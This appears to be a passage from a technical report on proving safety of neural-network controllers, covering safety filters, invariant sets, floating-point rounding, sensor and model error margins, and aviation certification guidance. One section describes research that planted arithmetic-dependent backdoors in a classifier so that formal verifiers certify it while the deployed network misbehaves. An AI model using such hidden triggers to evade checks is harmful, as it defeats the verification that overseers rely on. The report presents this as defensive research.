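A machine that starts in the set can never leave it, because a nominal action passes only if it leads to a state in the set, and the second condition guarantees that the backup's action does the same. The first condition ensures that every state in the set meets the constraint. The argument assumes that the learned model used to verify the backup matches the real machine throughout the set.

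In the car-following example, the backup is full braking. If the car holds a closing speed of 100 until the next decision, V will be 2 if the gap starts at 58 and −2 if it starts at 62. The filter therefore brakes only in the first case, which agrees with the proved envelope.

The nominal controller needs no verification, so it can be a network of any size. In verification-guided shielding, by contrast, the proof is about the network that controls the system. The filter also doesn't have to search a list of regions. Its value networks have two layers of 32 neurons, so evaluating V for the racing car takes 1,184 multiplications, whereas searching the unmerged boxes in Particle World takes up to 960,000 comparisons.

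The drawback is that the set can include only states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. If the backup performs poorly, the filter forbids states that a better controller could handle.

### Five simulated runs and a small car

Clement and colleagues tested the filter on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car that has to follow a path around obstacles. The certificate's four variables are the car's sideways distance from the path, its heading error, and the free space to the left and to the right. The nominal controller steers along a planned path, and the backup steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

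The simulation included a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbances to the measured heading and corridor. Each controller had five runs with randomly placed obstacles.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Backup in control, per cent of the time | Smallest distance to an obstacle, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 of 5 | 0 | −0.067 ± 0.037 |
| Backup | 4 of 5 | 100 | −0.041 ± 0.056 |
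| Nominal with filter | 0 of 5 | 58.2 ± 26.0 (all interventions) | 0.679 ± 0.677 |

Negative distances indicate a collision. The filter clearly helped, but five runs are too few to show how safe the car is, because a controller that collides in 45 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing five without a collision.

The car collided four times under the backup, even though a car that starts in the certified set under the backup provably never breaks the constraint. Either some runs started outside the set, or the simulated car did not behave like the model. One likely cause is that the model keeps the free room on both sides constant, whereas the room shrinks as the car approaches an obstacle. The car can then end up outside the set without any control error.

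The filter brakes when the predicted state lies outside the set or the car exceeds its operating limits. The proof does not cover this braking. The verified model describes steering per metre travelled and does not include speed, so it cannot be used to determine whether the car stops in time. Clement and colleagues do not report how often the car braked, and they did not test the nominal controller with emergency braking alone, so some of the improvement may come from braking rather than from the certificate.

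They then used the same certificate on a physical car, on a track it had not driven before. In a run without obstacles, the car stayed close to the nominal path. In another run, it passed six obstacles and returned towards the path. These runs show that the filter works on real hardware at driving speed, but two runs are too few to estimate a collision rate.

### Choosing the shape of the set first

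A designer can also fix the shape of the invariant set first, then train the controller to keep the state inside it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) do this for polytopes in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*. The state cannot leave the polytope if the motion at every point of the boundary is directed inwards or along the surface.

A plain box is often impossible. Take an object with position x₁ and velocity x₂, on which the controller exerts a force u, so that dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. In the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the object leaves from the corner (1, 1) whatever the force, because its velocity is positive. Cutting off this corner and the opposite one with the condition −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 solves the problem. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, three sides are easy to check:

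- Where x₁ = 1, the new condition gives x₂ ≤ 0, so x₁ does not grow.
- Where x₂ = 1, it gives x₁ between −1 and 0, so x₂ changes at a rate between −3 and −1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ − 2x₁ − 3x₂ = −2.

The other three sides follow by symmetry, so the polytope is forward invariant.

Harapanahalli and Coogan treat a sum such as x₁ + x₂ as an additional variable, which turns the polytope back into a box. Bound propagation then computes bounds on the controller's output on each face of the box, and a GPU checks all faces at once. Training penalizes every face where the bounds allow outward motion. Once no such face remains, the proof that the system cannot leave the region is complete.

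Harapanahalli and Coogan tested their method on a self-balancing vehicle with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2 per cent in each physical parameter. It took 150 seconds, most of it to set up the program. An earlier method, FI-ODE, took 2,758 seconds but certified a set with about 100 times the volume, or nearly five times the width in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that this is because FI-ODE can reshape its set during training, whereas their polytope is fixed.

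In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) let training determine the set. At every training step, they bound the states that the system can reach at each time step, and they penalise changes in these bounds late in the run. For a unicycle, the bounds for step 23 ended up inside the bounds for step 22, which proves that the box for step 22 is forward invariant. This box spans about 5.5 by 1.0 in position, and the goal is a square with sides of 1, so the vehicle stays near the goal but not necessarily inside it.

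Training also penalised the volume of the bounds. Two unicycle controllers trained with a strong and a weak penalty drove almost identically, but the strong penalty gave much tighter bounds. Training can therefore make a controller's behaviour easier to verify without much effect on the behaviour itself.

An invariant set can be computed without a trained controller. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* divides the states permitted by the constraints into small boxes, then repeatedly removes boxes for which it finds no permitted actions that lead back into the remaining set. There are finitely many boxes, so the process must end, and whatever remains is control invariant. An optimiser then chooses actions that keep the state in this set while the machine runs.

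### How many state variables

The largest systems for which these teams proved invariance differ widely in size.

| Work | System | Variables | Shape of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lujie Yang and colleagues | drone with lidar | 8 | learned level set within a box |
| Clement and colleagues | robot arm | 6 | learned level set |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | convoy of 28 vehicles | 56 | polytope chosen beforehand |
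| Chaudhury and colleagues | unicycle | 3 | box found during training |

Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller for a drone with six state variables, but they proved only that it reaches its goal and avoids the obstacles within 20 steps.

The number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The lidar drone has eight variables, four for its state and four for the estimation error. The robot arm has six, but its dynamics are linear and only its constraint is nonlinear. The cart-pole has only four, but its dynamics are nonlinear, and both training methods certified a smaller share of its feasible states.

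The convoy reaches 56 state variables because its proof needs no branch and bound. The number of faces grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, whereas the number of pieces in a subdivided state space can grow exponentially. The vehicles are also simple. Each has a position, a velocity and a limited acceleration, and all share one small controller that uses at most three pairs of measurements. Training time still rose from 7 seconds for four vehicles to 17 minutes for 28.

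## What the proof assumes about arithmetic, sensors and plant models

The invariance proofs assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic, receives the true state and controls a plant that matches its model. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly. A designer can often repair the proof by adding a margin for the errors, but needs a bound on how large they can get.

### Rounded numbers

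A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number it can store after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same happens at 2²⁴. A neuron adds many weighted inputs, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

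Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic rather than the network as deployed. Careful verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact output. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds computed for one order of addition can exclude the result of adding in another order, even for a sum of constants.

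To show how much differences in arithmetic can matter, the researchers built backdoors into a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.11 per cent. Each backdoor has a detector neuron whose sum depends on the arithmetic used. When the sum indicates the targeted kind of arithmetic, the network changes its answers and its accuracy falls to 0.11 per cent. The researchers used eight environments, combining two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes, to run the networks that detect the order of addition. Eight verifiers then checked every network on 100 images. A verifier passed a test only if it never declared the network robust. In the table, ω is the number at which adding 1 has no effect.

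| Test | Sum in the detector neuron | Result from left to right | Environments that triggered the backdoor | Verifiers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0, or 1 at higher precision | those with the targeted precision | 8 of 8 |
| Order1 | ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 5 of 8 | none |
| Order2 | 2/512 taken 512 times, ω, −ω | 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
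| Order3 | 1 taken 512 times, ω, −ω | 512 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed Order2. The other four verifiers, DeepPoly, DeepZ and two refinements of them, succeeded, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. Order3 is so far only a theoretical threat, because none of the environments added the numbers in an order that triggers it.

These backdoors are deliberate attacks, and ordinary training does not produce weights near 2⁵³. But rounding can still change an ordinary network's answer when two outputs are almost equal. Shanmugavelu and colleagues, whom Szász and colleagues cite, found inputs that a network misclassifies only because the order of operations changes.

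A margin can cover this effect. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit and 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. If a neuron adds 51 terms whose absolute values total 10, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about 0.00003. A verifier that widened its bounds by this amount at every neuron, with a little more for rounding the products, would cover every order of addition. It would also pass Order3. The absolute values there total about 2⁵⁴, so the allowance is about 1,026, and 512 ± 1,026 includes the 0 that triggers the backdoor.

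Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a deterministic environment, so that a verifier can follow the same operations with the same rounding, but they do not supply a verifier that is sound for deployed networks. A deterministic environment is more practical for a controller with a few hundred neurons, which can run on a single processor core, than for a large image network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which developers can bound the rounding error.

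### Certificates that a proof assistant checks

The verified network can differ from the deployed one even without rounding differences. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to a verifier. If one of these programs pads the edges of an image differently, for example, the verifier may prove a property of a function other than the deployed one.

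TorchLean closes this export gap for the operations it supports. George and colleagues define the network once, as a graph with a precise mathematical meaning, and use the same graph to run the network, compute its derivatives and check certificates.

TorchLean does not prove that the hardware computes exactly what the graph specifies. It includes a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, and George and colleagues prove that the model's basic operations follow their rounding rules as long as no number overflows. But they have to assume that a particular chip behaves like the model. On a GPU, the order of additions may also vary. TorchLean states these assumptions, so a user can see what remains unproved.

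The checked proofs are also weaker than the best unchecked ones. On 30 robustness problems for digit classifiers, TorchLean's own bounds proved 6, while an outside program found bounds good enough for 13. Lean must replay the outside bounds before they count as proofs. Even the replay in this test used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's logic does not cover.

The bit-level model is much slower. In an experiment with a neural controller and a Lyapunov function, a short refinement stage took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, about 80,000 times as long. But checking a finished certificate can be fast. For a simple linear digit classifier, the checker took 0.032 milliseconds per image and confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 images.

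### Shrinking the region by the measurement error

Suppose a sensor reports y when the true state is x, and the two never differ by more than δ. The true state is guaranteed to be in the certified region only if every state within δ of y is in that region. The controller must therefore use a smaller region that leaves out a strip of width δ along the border. For the small example network, the safe set is (−1, 3). With a sensor error of at most 0.2, the controller may use the network only for readings in (−0.8, 2.8).

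If the region is a box, the designer moves both ends of each side inward by the corresponding sensor's error. If the map consists of many boxes, it is better to shrink their union than to shrink each box separately, especially when there are thousands of small boxes. For example, with a sensor error of 0.2, the union of [0, 1] and [1, 2] shrinks to [0.2, 1.8], but shrinking the boxes separately leaves only [0.2, 0.8] and [1.2, 1.8]. Any box narrower than 0.4 disappears completely if the designer shrinks it alone.

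Shrinking the region guarantees that the machine is inside the original region now, but not after the next action. The plant x(t + 1) = x(t) + f(x(t))/2 never leaves (−1, 3) if the readings are exact. But if the sensor reads 0.2 too low at a true state of 2.95, the network receives 2.75 and returns 0.25, so the next state is 3.075. This is outside the safe set, although the reading was inside the shrunken region (−0.8, 2.8).

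A reading y > 1 is compatible with a true state of up to y + 0.2, so the next state stays below 3 only if

y + 0.2 + (3 − y)/2 < 3, which means y < 2.6.

The network may therefore act only on readings in (−0.8, 2.6), and a fallback controller must take over outside this interval. In larger systems, a verifier can include the measurement error as an extra input. Lujie Yang and colleagues similarly made their Lyapunov function depend on the estimation error as well as the state.

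Many sensors have no strict maximum error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, 4.6 per cent of them exceed 0.2. At ten readings per second, that is about one every two seconds. Allowing for an error of 0.5 reduces this to about one every two days if the errors are independent. But it also shrinks the region of trusted readings to (−0.5, 2.5), before accounting for the next step. Neither margin protects against a sensor that freezes or fails.

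### Why camera images are harder

A distance sensor's measurement error is a single number, but a camera has no comparable δ. A change in lighting can alter every pixel substantially while the car stays in the same place, but changing only a few pixels can hide a lane marking. A margin large enough to cover the change in lighting would also include images of different scenes, so a proof would usually fail.

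Allowing every possible pixel value does not work either. Cheng and colleagues report that verifiers then always find violations, but in images unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture. They therefore restricted the proof to neuron values within the range seen in training. Their data came from one section of the German A9 motorway, with variations such as the weather and the car's lane. The proof covers images from other roads only if their neuron values also fall within that range. The monitor can detect values outside the range, but it cannot detect an unfamiliar scene whose values stay inside it.

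Designers could instead use one network to estimate the car's position from the image, then shrink the certified region by the largest estimation error. This simplifies the control problem, but designers still have to know the largest error. Tests on a set of images can suggest a value but cannot prove that it holds for every image.

### Adding a margin for the plant model

A value function V certifies an invariant set with the help of a model that predicts the next state. Suppose that the real next state is never more than ε away from the prediction, and that V changes by at most L per unit of state. The real value can then exceed the predicted value by at most L·ε. To keep the machine in the set V ≤ 0, the value-function filter must accept an action only if

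V(predicted next state) ≤ −L·ε.

With L = 4 and ε = 0.02, the predicted value must be at most −0.08.

The backup controller needs the same margin, because otherwise it could take the machine out of the set after the filter has rejected another action. The proof must therefore show that, from every state with V ≤ 0, the backup leads to a predicted value of at most −0.08. A set certified without the margin may fail this stricter condition and need further training.

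In the car-following example, the margin can change the filter's decision. Without a margin, the filter lets the car hold a closing speed of 100 at a gap of 62, because the predicted V is −2. But if the real gap could be 1 smaller than the predicted 52 and the real closing speed 2 higher than 100, V could be as high as 102²/200 − 51 = 1.02, so the car would have to brake at a gap of 62.

A verifier can compute a bound on L because V is a known network, but it cannot compute ε the same way because the real machine has no exact formula.

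### Planning only where there is enough data

One way to estimate ε is to measure the model's error at known points and limit how fast it can grow between them. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, used this approach to plan movements with a learned model. If a state and action are within distance b of a training point, the model's error there is at most

ε = K·b + e,

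where e is the largest error at the training points and K is the fastest rate at which the error can change. In their one-dimensional example, K = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so ε is about 0.186.

The trusted domain consists of balls around training points, excluding the points where the model's error was unusually large. The planner keeps each planned state and action at least ε inside this domain, so a prediction error cannot take the machine out of it. This is the same shrinking operation as for a sensor error.

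K is unknown, so the team estimated it from samples:

1. Draw many pairs of points, calculate how fast the model's error changes between the two points in each pair, and keep the highest rate.
2. Repeat this to collect many such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which extreme value theory predicts for maxima with a finite upper limit. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of K.
4. Test the fit statistically and add a margin, so that the estimate is high enough with a chosen probability ρ.

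The method needs three constants of this kind, one for the model's error and two for the model itself. With ρ = 0.975 for each and independent samples, the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93 per cent. If they are, the guarantee holds for every step of every plan. The remaining 7 per cent is the chance that at least one estimate is too low, not the chance of an accident on each run.

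The 93 per cent figure is approximate because the theory holds in the limit of infinitely many pairs, and because passing a statistical test does not prove that the distribution fits. Samples can also miss a small area where the error changes very fast, just as random tests can miss the narrow spike in the first section. The trusted domain is therefore what this report calls an estimated region.

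While the plan runs, a feedback rule chooses each action so that the model predicts the state will return to the plan in one step. The planner checks beforehand that such an action exists within the machine's limits. The real state then stays within ε of the plan. All three tests were simulations, and the table gives the largest deviations from the plan with feedback.

| System | Training points | Guaranteed limit ε | Largest deviation, trusted domain | Largest deviation, ordinary planner |
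|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Drone with six state variables | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The ordinary planner ignored the trusted domain and did not check whether feedback could correct its plan. Knuth and colleagues gave it an advantage in the first two tests by counting the better result from two models, one trained on more data. The planner's average deviation for the arm was only 0.09, so the large deviations there were exceptions.

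The guaranteed limit on deviation can be very loose. For the drone, ε is about 17 times the largest deviation in the table. With L = 4, a value-function filter using this ε would need a margin of 0.54. But in a separate test of the arm with obstacles, the largest deviation was 0.107, close to the limit of 0.111.

None of the 500 drone plans or 20 arm plans around obstacles led to a collision. The team checked the arm for collisions only at random positions around each plan, so the guarantee does not cover the arm's obstacle avoidance.

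The method requires a plant without random noise, because noise can give the same state and action two different outcomes, which makes the estimated rate infinite. The feedback rule also needs at least as many controls as state variables. The simulated drone had six controls, whereas an ordinary quadrotor has only four rotors. Gaussian processes, another way to learn a plant model, can represent noise, but Knuth and colleagues point out that the model's uncertainty grows over long plans unless a suitable feedback controller is already available.

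### What aviation guidance asks for

Even with suitable margins, a proof covers only the requirement and inputs its author specified. The requirement can be wrong, as with the ACAS Xu property φ₂, whose violations were harmless. The hybrid aircraft design reduced this risk by requiring agreement with a lookup table that was already part of an aviation standard.

In a discussion paper on AI in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". This evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and control of the system's configuration. A certificate can supply part of the verification evidence. Configuration control matters because the certificate applies only to one set of weights, and a change of software library or processor may change the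 arithmetic.

EASA's guidance distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for defining both. They noted in their 2025 preprint that developers had no further guidance on how to do this. For a controller with a few sensor inputs, some of the operating conditions in these domains translate directly into a box, meaning a range for each input, that a verifier can check. Others, such as icing, may not correspond to any network input, so engineers need other evidence and monitoring for them.

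EASA's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. The agency published its first proposed regulations in November 2025, presenting them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that responses to the comments were still outstanding in September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

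In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper. EASA says the draft extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers in this report. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and assuring aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

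The US research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them. Until the joint standard is final, developers cannot be sure how much a proof about a network will help an application for approval.
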